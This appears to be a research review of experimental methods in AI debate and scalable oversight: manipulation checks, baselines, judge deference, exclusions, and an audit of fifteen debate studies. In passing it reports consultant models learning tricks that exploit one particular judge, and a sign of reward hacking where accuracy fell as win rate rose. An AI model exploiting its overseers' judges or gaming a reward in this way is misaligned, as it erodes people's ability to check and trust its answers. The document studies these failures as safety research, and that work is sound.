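Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people for five experiments and kept 507. They excluded those who failed the attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the numbers who began with true and false general beliefs. They did not report how many people they removed for each reason, including failing the attention check. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of the five experiments, in which 92 people judged debates alone.

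The table shows how many judges changed their answers, using counts calculated from the published percentages. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single expert instead of reading a debate.

| Protocol | Began with the right answer | Switched to the wrong one | Began with the wrong answer | Switched to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
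| Consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

After a debate, judges who had been wrong were about three times as likely to change their answer as judges who had been right. After a consultancy, the two groups switched at about the same rate, as we would expect if they were responding to the consultant's confidence rather than the truth of its argument. Judges in both conditions answered the same question twice, so repetition alone can't explain why debate did better. This is fairly good evidence that human judges weighed the arguments.

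The size of the benefit is less certain. The starting accuracy of 41.3% is below chance, probably in part because the false statements were designed to be plausible. With only 92 judges, the final 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so debate may have done little more than bring misled judges back to chance. The final accuracy after consultancy was 48.8%, which samples of this size can't reliably distinguish from 57.6%. Judges who began with a false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them were still wrong at the end.

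Judges' confidence was a poor guide to which protocol worked. It rose by 16 points after a consultancy, which didn't improve accuracy, and by 10 points after a debate, which did. When groups of judges discussed a debate, their confidence rose further while their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. Among judges who had read a debate, though, including those who later discussed it, the most confident were right more often: 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right, compared with 61% overall.

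### Model judges that agree too easily

A model judge may have learned to agree with whoever is talking to it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. It also notes that the judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

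This puts a limit on how well the judge can do. When the consultant argues for the right answer half the time,

accuracy = 0.5 + (agreement when the consultant is right − agreement when it is wrong) / 2

If half the consultants are honest, a judge that agrees with the consultant 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate. It reaches that maximum by agreeing with every honest consultant and 80% of the dishonest ones (0.5 + 0.2 / 2 = 60%). With 72% agreement, the maximum is 78%. Some of debate's lead over consultancy in Khan and colleagues' study must therefore come from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. Adding an opponent can counter this weakness of consultancy, but a less gullible judge might do so with fewer resources.

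The researchers tried this by fine-tuning the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on verdicts that people had given in two earlier debate studies. They wanted a calibrated judge, one that is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The confidence it stated when asked was too extreme, so they instead used the probability it assigned to each debater's name. On transcripts held back from training, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original.

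The trained judge was, if anything, too sceptical at first. It sided with an early version of the consultant only 36% of the time, and with the fully trained consultant about half the time. The researchers suspect this was because the judge had learned from transcripts in which the consultant was a person or GPT-4, while the new consultant was a much smaller model. A judge calibrated on one set of speakers may not be calibrated on another. A judge trained to expect an honest consultant half the time would also be miscalibrated in ordinary use, where the model is usually right.

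The table gives the trained judge's accuracy on 433 questions about stories it could not see, averaged over different stages of the experts' training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant shrank to two points when the judge could read arguments from a consultant for each answer side by side. Those consultants could not see or answer each other's arguments, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. One-round debates, where nobody could reply, did as well as two-round debates. Either the debaters were not refuting each other effectively or the judge was not using their refutations.

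Training the debaters to win made the judge four points more accurate, while training the consultants to persuade did not make it more accurate. To find out whether the debaters and consultants had learned to exploit this particular judge, the researchers showed their arguments to GPT-4o, which they had not trained as a judge. Debaters who did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks that worked on only one judge. The consultants also grew repetitive, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

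### Position and length

Judges can also respond to an argument's position or length. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in two orders, once with the true side first and once with it second. Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well in both, but small open-weight models did not. After a debate, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% and 42.4%.

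These figures also show that Gemma chose the first argument 67.7% of the time when it was true and 72.7% of the time when it was false, so its choices were no useful guide to the truth. Llama chose the first argument 83.3% of the time when it was true and 57.6% of the time when it was false, so it was using some of the content despite strongly favoring the first argument.

Showing both orders is good practice because a judge's preference for one position cancels out in the average, but the judge still has that preference. Gemma answered 72.3% of the questions correctly before reading a debate and 47.5% afterwards. That is a fair result about Gemma as a judge, but weak evidence about debate for judges that can follow one. Comparing accuracy in the two orders is therefore a useful check on the judge. Neither position is safe for the honest side. In an earlier study where debaters spoke in turn,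 Carro and colleagues found a bias towards the second speaker.

Length matters to model judges too. In the DeepMind training experiment, the critic won almost every question by writing longer and longer responses until the team imposed a word limit. Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same length limit, which removes much of this problem but can't make a judge check what it reads. Elasky and colleagues found that two of their judges checked less once a critic had joined.

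### Models told what to believe

The commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges already knew most of the answers, and were right 85–93% of the time before reading a debate. To create room for improvement, the researchers gave each model a general belief in its standing instructions, true in half the cases and false in the other half. They also gave three open-weight models a personal background, such as a religion and a political affiliation, and tried "persona capping" on them, which adjusts a model's internal activations to resemble those associated with a certain type of person, such as a science sceptic who is afraid of flying.

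As a manipulation check, they then recorded how often the judge chose the specific statement that matched its assigned belief before each debate. Judges that received the belief through their instructions did so 87% of the time on average. For the open-weight models, the best combination of methods reached 79%, and persona capping alone reached 58%.

These percentages overstate how well the judges adopt their assigned beliefs, because a judge that ignored its belief would still score 50%. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time without an assigned belief. If it ignores the belief, its answers will match a true one 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, which averages 50%. The average is 50% whatever the model's starting accuracy. The 58% for persona capping is therefore close to no effect, and the 79% is a little over halfway from no effect to complete uptake.

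Complete uptake isn't necessarily the right target, though. The human participants' general beliefs matched their specific answers only 67% of the time, since someone can doubt that supersonic aircraft exist and still guess correctly about American policy. Models that matched 87% of the time were more consistent than people who actually held the beliefs, so they may have been playing a part as instructed rather than being mistaken.

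The effect of debate on the commercial models supports this to some extent. The table gives accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
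| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

When the judges were assigned no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. These judges had little room to improve, and Carro and colleagues suggest that some may also have been too close in ability to the debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

With assigned beliefs, the overall averages for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed between 50% and 54%. These flat averages don't establish a null result, because if every judge simply answered as instructed, half would be right and half wrong, and the average would be 50% before and after any debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards their assigned belief, whether it was true or false, while people with a false general belief moved towards the truth.

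The instructions were ambiguous because they told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these requests as contradictory, and that some of the mixed results may reflect how each model resolved the conflict. Still, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their answers often enough to improve significantly overall, so the assigned beliefs could be dislodged.

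The null results for model judges are therefore hard to interpret whatever the manipulation check shows. Where the belief did not take hold, the judge mostly kept its own knowledge and had less room to improve. Where the belief did take hold, the judge had room to improve, but it may have been wrong because it was following its instructions, which an argument about aircraft would not change.

A positive control could separate these explanations. The experimenters could show a judge with a false assigned belief a verified fact that settles the question, with no debate. If the judge still gives the false answer, the prompt is keeping it from changing its answer, and its response to a debate is uninformative. If the judge switches to the true answer after seeing the fact but not after a debate, the null result is evidence that the debate failed to persuade it. Another option is to use questions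 whose answers the judge can't know, such as those about hidden stories, so the experimenters don't have to assign it a false belief.

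## How can the checks themselves mislead, and how should they be run?

The checks are themselves experiments, so they can also go wrong. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such checks, because many of their theories concern states that nobody can produce directly, such as anxiety or fatigue. An experimenter gives people a frightening or tiring task and hopes it produces the state. Oversight researchers face a similar problem when they try to create an expert who knows more than the judge, or a judge who weighs arguments.

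### The case for checking

Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, argue that a hypothesis that one variable affects another predicts an effect only if the experimenter has managed to change the first variable. They therefore see little scientific value in large replication projects that report failures without checking the manipulation. Mutz and Pemantle (2015), in *Standards for Experimental Research*, make a similar case in political science, calling it "a highly unrealistic assumption" that treatments are consistently effective.

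Fiedler and colleagues also distinguish three levels of check. An attention check shows only that participants read the instructions. A genuine manipulation check measures whether the treatment changed what it was supposed to change, and a diagnostic check also measures whether it changed anything else that could explain the result.

In an oversight experiment, asking the judge what the debate was about is an attention check, while scoring the experts and the judge on the same questions is a manipulation check. Researchers often create the expert advantage by using a smaller model as the judge, but a smaller model reasons worse as well as knowing less, so a null result could come from its inability to follow any argument. A diagnostic check could test for this by giving the judge all the facts and a sound argument, then seeing whether it reaches the right conclusion.

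Fiedler and colleagues accept that not every experiment needs its own check once earlier work has validated a method. This helps less in oversight research, where a new model or a reworded prompt can change what the earlier check measured.

### A check can change the judge

Hauser and colleagues point out that a check may change how participants think. They describe a study in which sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives, but not if the experimenters first asked them about their feelings. In other experiments, the ease of a memory task affected people's later judgments only if they had first rated how easy it was, so the check may have created the effect.

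A dispute about smiling shows how hard it can be to tell whether a check has changed an experiment's result. In the original study, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A replication in several laboratories found no such effect, but it also filmed participants and told them the recording would show whether they followed instructions. A later team ran the experiment with and without the camera. The effect appeared only without it, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size.

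Asking judges questions can also change how they judge. Quizzing them about a transcript before the verdict may make them read it more carefully, and asking whether the expert might be lying may make them suspicious. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges chose an answer both before and after the debate, and some may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

Hauser and colleagues recommend testing for this with four groups, one for each combination of treatment or no treatment and check or no check. They also suggest measures that participants don't notice, such as reaction times. The answering times in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study are an example. If the check is moved to the end of the experiment, people may infer what they felt from what they did. A judge may report having trusted an expert because they have just accepted the expert's answer.

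Researchers can also check the treatment on different people beforehand. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, a 2026 study of health communication, moved its checks into separate pilot tests after early trials showed that the longer questionnaire tired participants.

When the judge is a model, researchers can copy the conversation just before the verdict, ask the copy the check questions, and then discard it, so the judge that gives the verdict never sees the questions. However, the copy's answers show what the model can report when asked, which may be more than it uses without being prompted.

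### What a pass leaves open

A successful check shows only that the treatment affected the check. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, argue that researchers infer far more than this. They asked 101 people at a social psychology conference in Geneva to review an abstract about whether a likeable speaker is more persuasive. The abstract made the speaker likeable by describing her commitment to student activities, which could also have raised her status or put readers in a better mood.

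Half of the reviewers read that participants had rated the speaker's likeability and that this check had succeeded. The other half read nothing about a check. In the second group, 71% thought adding a check would establish likeability as the cause, while only 40% of the first group thought the successful check did so. Researchers seem to value a check more when it is missing than when it has succeeded.

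An earlier paper co-written by Sigall had made one exception for null results, where a successful check might at least show that the treatment had worked. Fayant and colleagues doubt this too, because the treatment may have changed something that merely accompanies the intended state, and the check may have detected that instead. *Making inferential leaps* (2022) goes further, calling checks "at best uninformative" and recommending direct tests of rival explanations.

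Successful checks may also be too common to separate good experiments from bad ones. The meta-analysis *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* covers experiments that tried to make people think more or less carefully about moral dilemmas. Of the 58 effect sizes from studies with a check, 56 came from studies that reported a successful one. The average effect in those studies did not differ significantly from the average in the others. Researchers may be leaving out failed checks, or the checks may be too easy to pass.

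These criticisms apply mainly to checks used to infer a hidden state. Some oversight checks measure what the researcher wants to know directly. For example, a researcher can find out whether the experts answer the experiment's questions better than the judge by scoring both. But the criticisms apply again when the score is used to infer something else. Elasky and colleagues' debaters all solved more problems than their judges, but this did not guarantee that they were better at spotting errors in an answer. Carro and colleagues' model judges mostly gave answers that matched their assigned beliefs, but this did not show that they held those beliefs.

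### Dropping the judges who fail

Researchers often exclude participants who fail a check, since someone who ignored the material can't show its effect. If the check comes after random assignment, excluding them can create the differences between groups that randomisation was meant to prevent. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in leading political science journals had excluded participants or adjusted the analysis based on a variable the treatment could have affected.

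Their example is a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers compare only the students whose political interest is low after the class with untaught students whose interest is also low. The class has already raised interest among the students who were easier to persuade, so the taught students left in the comparison are mostly those least likely to vote, while the untaught group still includes many who could have been persuaded. The comparison could suggest that the class lowered turnout even if it raised it.

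The same thing can happen with judges. Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and half the judges in each group are careless. Careful judges are right 80% of the time and careless judges 50%, so both groups score 65%. After the verdict, the researchers ask a question about the transcript, and every careful judge passes. Among careless judges, 80% pass in consultancy, where transcripts are short, but only 20% pass in debate, where they are longer. Once the researchers exclude everyone who failed, accuracy is 75% for debate and 67% for consultancy, a difference that comes entirely from the exclusions. Equal failure rates would not rule out the problem, because different kinds of people may fail under each protocol.

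Carro and colleagues' attention check came after the debate and asked about one of its details, so the check could have affected their comparison of debate with consultancy. Parrish and colleagues gave their single-turn judges a reading test before the experiment. Testing beforehand limits which judges the results apply to, but it can't make one protocol look better than another. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* describes another risk, that the outcome itself affects attention. For example, a judge who reaches a verdict early may stop reading and then fail a question about the rest of the transcript.

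Exclusions can also decide whether a result counts as null. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory that using self-control depletes a limited resource. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not significant with the planned exclusions, but 0.08 and significant with everyone included. The estimates are almost the same, so a reader who saw only whether each was significant would think the exclusions mattered much more than they did.

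It is safer to screen judges before assigning them to a protocol and to include everyone assigned in the main analysis. Results with exclusions can appear alongside it.

### Treatments that work only in part

Keeping everyone in the analysis has a cost. If only some judges read the arguments, the average over all of them understates how much the arguments help a judge who reads them. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends an instrumental-variable analysis, which uses random assignment to estimate the effect of the state that the treatment was meant to produce. In the simplest case,

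effect of reading the arguments = difference in accuracy between groups / difference in the share of judges who read them

Suppose 60% of the judges who receive the arguments read them, and judges who receive the arguments are 3 points more accurate than judges who don't. The estimated effect on the judges who read them is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. This estimate is valid only if receiving the arguments affects accuracy solely through judges reading them. Skipped arguments might still affect accuracy by cluttering the screen or using up time, which would make the estimate wrong.

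Dividing the difference between groups by the share of judges who read can't turn a null result into a positive one, because zero divided by any share is still zero. It does show how large an effect is still possible. If the difference is 0 points, give or take 4, the effect of reading is 0 give or take about 7 when 60% of judges read, and 0 give or take 40 when only 10% do.

The paper's example is a replication of ego depletion. It appears to be the one with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories described in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*. After its null result, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) argued in *Misguided effort with elusive implications* that the task had not required self-control, citing participants' own reports. They also noted that manipulation checks for ego depletion are hard to obtain because people usually can't report the change. If so, reports that nothing changed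 are weak evidence that the task failed.

*The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a later defence of the theory, cites a reanalysis by Junhua Dang and argues that the replication mostly failed to induce depletion and so hardly tested the theory. The instrumental-variable analysis allowed for the manipulation working only partly and still supported the null. It rests on assumptions that the data can't fully confirm, but it is a better response to a partial failure than dropping the replication or ignoring the problem.

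Like the defenders of ego depletion, supporters of debate can blame any null result on the experiment, by proposing that the debaters argued too poorly. Michael and colleagues proposed this about GPT-4, and they had some evidence, such as the repeated quotations. But the explanation is more convincing if researchers decide beforehand how well the debaters must argue and what to conclude if they fall short.

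### Gates before training

Checks are most useful before the expensive part of a study. For example, Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a team that wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. Before using reinforcement learning, the team specified what the models had to achieve without it.

The task used questions about *QuALITY* stories hidden from the judge, each with two possible answers. A debater model wrote one opening argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument. Before going ahead, the team wanted sensible arguments for both right and wrong answers, because a model that refuses to defend a falsehood can't argue both sides. It also wanted the debater's win rate to rise steadily when the team generated more arguments and kept the most convincing one, a quick approximation of training.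 Finally, judges who read the arguments had to beat "blind" judges who saw only the question and the two answers. They didn't have to match a judge who had read the story, which the team thought would probably require training.

The team judged that the models met these criteria, but the published version gives no numerical thresholds. The team then trained the debater and the judge together. The table shows the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions, averaged over debaters of different strengths.

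| Judge's training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Guessing between two answers would score 50%, but the blind judge scored about 67%. It may have remembered some of the stories or picked up clues in the wording of the answers. Without the blind judge, a reader would have credited the arguments with a 23-point gain at step 0 instead of 6. The team also trained the blind judge on the same questions as the other judge, and the blind judge's accuracy on new questions stayed flat, so the other judge is unlikely to have improved by learning to recognise right answers from their wording.

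The update reports no ceiling. If the ceiling is taken to be the 92.5% that Khan and colleagues measured for a different model, the trained judge recovered about 42% of the gap between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 50%, that figure would have been 65%.

The team had hoped that the judge would become more accurate as both debaters became stronger, but its accuracy did not clearly rise. Radhakrishnan thought the likely reason was the limited ability of current models. That may be right, but the earlier tests were meant to show that these models were good enough. None of them had tested whether stronger debaters made judges more accurate, so the team had no agreed way to interpret the null result.

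Registered reports make this kind of planning formal. A journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever they find. Journals commonly ask for outcome-neutral tests, which check that the experiment worked properly whether or not the hypothesis is true. For registered replication reports, they also ask for any "necessary manipulation checks", as Hauser and colleagues note. The floor, a judge's unaided accuracy, is outcome-neutral because it doesn't depend on whether debate works.

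### What a control costs

Positive controls are cheap because their effects should be large. To detect a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

judgments per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose unaided judges are right 60% of the time and an aid known to help should raise this to 80%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 judgments per group. If the protocol under test is expected to raise accuracy only to 70%, the experiment needs 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 per group.

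If the main comparison has 350 judgments per group, the positive control can reuse its unaided group and needs only about 40 judgments of its own, which adds about 6% to the total. But an experiment with 80 judgments per group would usually pass its control and still detect a 10-point gain from debate only about a quarter of the time. Passing the control shows that the experiment can detect a large effect, so the main comparison still needs a sample large enough to detect the smaller one.

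The formula assumes that judgments are independent. People who judge the same question tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 questions with four judges each provide less information than 80 questions with one judge each. If the correlation between judgments of the same question is 0.3, the 80 judgments from the 20 questions provide about as much information as 42 independent ones.

Running more checks also makes a sound setup more likely to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% brings this to 81%. For a control expected to move accuracy from 60% to 80%, a 95% chance of passing requires about 130 judgments per group instead of 80.

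### Reading a null

The meaning of a null result depends on which of the four checks pass. These test whether there is room to improve (including whether an aid known to help does so here), whether experts have an advantage at classifying answers, whether the oracle control works, and whether judges understand and follow the rules.

| Room | Advantage | Oracle | Rules | What a null suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
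| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The protocol did not help with these experts. The judge can recognise the truth when someone presents it well, so the experts probably failed to find or explain it. |
| Fail | Any | Any | Any | Very little. The judge already knew the answers, or no help could have improved its accuracy. |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | The experts had little to add. The protocol might still work with stronger ones. |
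| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | The judge can't use honest arguments in this format, or the oracle didn't settle the questions. If the oracle was sound, this counts against the protocol for judges like these. |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Judges may have misunderstood the task. Correct the instructions and repeat the control before drawing a conclusion. |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The broken rules did not stop honesty from winning with extra help, but may have hidden a smaller benefit in ordinary debates. |
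| Pass | Pass | Not run | Pass | Either the experts argued badly or the judge missed good arguments. The experiment can't show which. |

Researchers can measure the judge's room for improvement and the debaters' advantage over the judge before anyone debates, and if either is too small, they can avoid running the rest of the experiment. The oracle control isn't fully outcome-neutral, because an honest side that knows the truth can still lose if debate itself fails, as with obfuscated arguments. A known-helpful aid, such as showing the judge the decisive passage, should raise accuracy whether or not debate works. If the aid works and the oracle doesn't, the problem is more likely to be in the debate than in the questions or the interface.

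### When deference is the result

Judges sometimes understand the rules but don't follow them. For example, a judge who has a reason to be accurate and knows the expert may be lying might still accept the answer because the expert sounds confident. One researcher might call this a failed manipulation and exclude the judge, while another might consider it the experiment's most important finding.

Whether to exclude deferential judges depends on what the experiment is for. If researchers want to know whether debate can help a judge who weighs the arguments, including deferential judges obscures the answer. If they want to know whether debate would help the people or models who will do the judging, deferential judges belong in the results, because a protocol that works only for judges who never defer to confident arguments may not be much use.

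Excluding deferential judges can also hide a benefit. In another invented example, judges who weigh the arguments are right 80% of the time, and judges who defer to the expert are right 50% of the time, because the experts are. If 40% of judges defer to a consultant and only 10% defer after a debate, accuracy is 68% with consultancy and 77% with debate. Removing the deferential judges raises both protocols to 80% and hides debate's advantage, which came entirely from making judges less likely to defer.

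To decide whether to fix a fault or treat it as a finding, it helps to ask whether it would still be there when people used the protocol for real work. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study, judges rarely abstained because the pay scheme gave them almost no reason to. The experimenters had created that problem and were right to fix it. Recchia and colleagues' judges are a harder case. They knew that the model made mistakes, yet became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them. People who use such a model at work would probably do the same, so it makes more sense to treat the judges' behaviour as a finding.

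Training may reduce some of the judges' deference. Radhakrishnan found that the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which debater was stronger, though less so for the trained judge than for the untrained one. Researchers could therefore give judges the training, feedback and pay that a real user of the protocol could provide, and treat any remaining deference as part of the result. They should set the amount of preparation before seeing the verdicts. Otherwise, they could keep retraining the judges until debate appears to work.

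They also need to measure deference on questions where the expert is wrong, since a judge can score well just by agreeing with an expert who is usually right. The verified-fact control suggested for judges with assigned beliefs works here too, because a judge who sides with a confident expert against a verified fact is giving the expert's confidence more weight than the evidence.

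## How often do published oversight studies include these checks?

A single search found no systematic audit of these checks in oversight experiments, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest match is *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which reviews 274 randomised trials, from 246 papers, of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. About three quarters of the trials took place in a lab or used written scenarios, and just over half concerned medicine. As in oversight experiments, participants had to decide how far to trust a system's advice, but the algorithm wasn't deliberately arguing for a wrong answer.

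The review also shows how unreliable a count like this can be. The reviewers used Elicit, an AI research tool, for the first pass. They then excluded 43 of the 289 papers it had included and corrected its record of the trial design 95 times. They also corrected its record of whether a trial dealt with repeated exposure to the algorithm 36 times, changing a "no" to a "yes" in 22 cases. Anything a reader overlooks is recorded as absent, so recorded absences are the least reliable part of a count.

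### What the count covers

The count below is new and not exhaustive. It covers fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that test debate or other ways for a weaker judge to use stronger experts. No second coder has checked the marks, and someone else applying the same rules would probably change a few of them.

One of the fifteen, a 2026 post by the research group Arcadia Alignment, tests a cheap substitute for training debaters. The team generates many answers and keeps the ones that win, instead of rewarding a model for winning over many rounds. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500. A weaker model then judges the results, and the team measures how often the winning solution is correct. Adding a critic generally raised this figure, but selecting the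 most effective critiques made no detectable difference.

The count leaves out *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025). It measures success rates in four games (mafia, debate, backdoor code and wargames), so floors and ceilings for a judge's accuracy are hard to apply to it. According to Elasky and colleagues, its main result was that, at a fixed gap in playing strength, oversight succeeded most often in debate, and that success became rarer in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

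These are the rules for the marks.

| Check | Yes | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Judges answered the study's questions with no help, either in a separate condition or before the arguments | They could see some of the evidence or chose from a different set of answers, or the figure describes a trained model instead of the judge |
| Ceiling | Judges with all the evidence answered the study's own questions | The study borrowed or estimated the figure, measured it on only some tasks, or measured it for a trained model |
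| Known-helpful aid | Help other than the protocol raised judges' accuracy under the protocol's own conditions | Nothing shows that the aid helped, the aid was a version of the protocol, or it improved something other than the judge's accuracy |
| Expert advantage | The study scored experts and judge on the same questions | It scored them in different ways, or relied on giving the experts evidence or time that the judge lacked |
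| Honest side given the truth | An honest expert with an oracle faced an opponent, and a matching run left the oracle out | Experts had the full evidence or some use of the true answers, without that comparison |
| Judge comprehension or attention | The study directly tested whether judges understood the task, paid attention or used the arguments properly | The evidence is indirect, such as a survey, a screening round or the rate at which judges agree with an expert |

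"None found" means that no qualifying check was found in the published account. The team may still have run one, so the totals are closer to minimums. "N/A" marks studies without opposing experts, where there is no honest side to help. Public leaderboard scores don't count as a measure of expert advantage because they come from different questions from the study's. If a study has several experiments or kinds of judge, the mark describes the one with the better check.

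### The fifteen studies

The result column describes the protocols each study tested. It matches the short survey of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* wherever the two overlap.

| Study | Result | Floor | Ceiling | Aid | Expert advantage | Honest side | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Null | Partly | None found | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
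| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Null | None found | None found | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Recchia and colleagues | Null | Yes | None found | None found | Yes | N/A | Partly |
| Bowman and colleagues | Positive | Yes | Partly | None found | Yes | N/A | None found |
| Khan and colleagues | Positive | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Positive | None found | None found | None found | Partly | Partly | Partly |
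| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Positive | Yes | None found | None found | Partly | Partly | None found |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Positive | Partly | Partly | None found | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Mixed | Yes | None found | None found | Partly | Partly | None found |
| Michael and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | Partly | None found | Partly | Partly | Partly |
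| Kenton and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | Partly | None found | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Elasky and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | None found | None found | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | None found | None found | None found | None found | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mixed | Partly | None found | None found | Yes | None found | Partly |
| Arcadia Alignment | Mixed | Partly | None found | Partly | None found | None found | None found |

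The totals are as follows.

| Check | Yes | Partly | None found | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Known-helpful aid | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Expert advantage on the same questions | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Honest side given the truth | 0 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge comprehension or attention | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 88 applicable marks, 20 are a full "yes". Only the study by Elasky and colleagues has three full yeses, and none has more. If every "partly" counted as a "yes", 13 studies would have floors and 13 would have an expert advantage, but only five would have ceilings and four would have known-helpful aids. The honest-side control would change the most, from no studies to nine, so its count depends most on how strict the scoring rules are.

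Floors are common because they are easy to run and readers expect an unaided baseline. Ceilings are rarer, sometimes for a good reason. If the experts' advantage is skill rather than a hidden document, there is no obvious text to give the judge. But four of the ten studies without a ceiling used *QuALITY* stories, where a ceiling requires only a judge with the whole story and enough time to read it.

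Only one study has a "yes" for a known-helpful aid, which probably undercounts the studies with model judges. A model judge has no time limit, so letting it read the hidden article both sets a performance ceiling and tests whether it can use help under the experiment's own conditions. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both did this. With human judges these are separate checks, so the 90-second snippets in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study count on their own.

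Arcadia Alignment counts as "partly" because it controlled for length. A debate adds text, so any gain might come from the extra computation. The team gave the solver a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Accuracy rose on all three kinds of task, so the measure could register an improvement. Debate still did better than longer thinking on coding problems and grid puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

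The same post includes a manipulation check that fits none of the six columns. It tested whether picking the best of ten or twenty answers put real pressure on the solver, as training would. The solver's win rate rose by more than 20 points, and in some settings its accuracy fell as its win rate rose, which is a sign of reward hacking. Both results suggest that the pressure was real. Training may still produce tricks that the original model would almost never use, and selecting among that model's answers can't find those.

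For expert advantage, a "yes" means that a study measured the gap, whatever it found. The model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* starts out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems and overtakes it during training. Kenton and colleagues' measurement was largely incidental: they used the debaters' model as one of the four judges, so they reported its unaided score with the others.

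No study has the full honest-side control. Most of the nine partial marks go to experiments in which both debaters could read the story, so the honest one had the evidence but wasn't told which answer was right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already believed, though it used subjective questions with no right answer. If the same holds for factual questions, a debater that doesn't believe the correct answer may defend it badly, and an oracle that tells it the answer could improve its arguments as well as its information.

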